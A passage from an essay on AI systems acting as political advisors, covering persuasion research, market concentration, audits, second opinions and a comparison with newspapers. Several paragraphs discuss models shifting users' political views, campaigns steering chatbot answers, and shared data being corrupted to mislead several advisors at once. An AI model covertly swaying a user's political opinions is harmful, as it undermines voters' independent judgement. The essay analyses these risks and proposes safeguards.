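Personal information about a user may add less to an advisor's persuasiveness than people fear. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises earlier research in which tailoring arguments to people's demographics or initial opinions had little effect on persuasion compared with using a larger model or training it differently. But years of a user's email would give an advisor much more information about her than her age and party do.

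The effect of repeated conversations is just as uncertain. A one-point shift might fade between conversations, or a hundred small shifts on different subjects might gradually change which party Ruth thinks is on her side. Researchers could learn more by tracking users' opinions while a provider moved them to a new model in random order over several months. Differences between users who had moved and those who hadn't would show the effect of the change, without anyone having to deceive them.

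### More suppliers, audits and second opinions

More suppliers would help most if they trained their own models on different material, since models from forty companies could still lean the same way if they were all trained on the same web pages. A popular model that was also unusually persuasive would have more influence than its share of users alone would give it. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on a total of 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

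Shared sources also let outsiders influence several advisors at once. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a group that recruits left-leaning candidates, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. As remedies, Hall suggests in Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026) that election authorities publish every party's positions in a standard form that any model can read, and that newspapers license their reporting to AI companies instead of blocking them. He also wants advisors to check candidates' promises against their voting records, because otherwise a campaign with a good website could win recommendations simply by promising what voters want. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta.

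Audits are easier in a concentrated market. The Dutch authority had to test only four chatbots, and a correction to one popular model can reach all of its users. But auditors need something to compare the answers with, such as a voting guide. If every company trained its model to match the same guide, all the models could repeat its mistakes.

Ruth could also get a second opinion. If three advisors are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will still be right only 70% of the time, and their agreement will give her false confidence. She should ask the second advisor before showing it the first one's answer, because models can be drawn towards an opinion they have seen. A researcher quoted in Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* built a system of three agents that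 must each commit to a prediction before seeing the others'. This stops the agents from copying each other, but someone who corrupted the data they all read could still mislead all three.

### Newspapers were concentrated too

Many towns once had a single newspaper, and some countries had only two or three television channels. Democracies survived with so few sources, and those sources could do a lot of good. *Building Political Superintelligence* cites research by Snyder and Strömberg, who found that Americans with more newspaper coverage of their representatives knew more about them and voted less by party, and that the representatives worked harder. Germany's Wahl-o-Mat is also a single source, and according to Hall more than 21 million people used it in 2021.

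An advisor even has some advantages over a newspaper. Ruth can ask it for the other side of the argument, or why it left out the schools. Readers can't question a biased newspaper, and they may not have another one to buy.

But everyone could read what the newspaper printed. If it misrepresented the data-centre tax, a teacher could point to the article and write to the editor, and a historian could still find it fifty years later. Wahl-o-Mat's users all see the same questions, and its method is public. An advisor answers each user privately and may give two neighbours different answers. Providers could partly address this by publishing, each day before a vote, what their advisors say when a new user with no history asks how to vote. The teacher could then challenge a mistake before people voted, though she still wouldn't know what the advisor had told Ruth.
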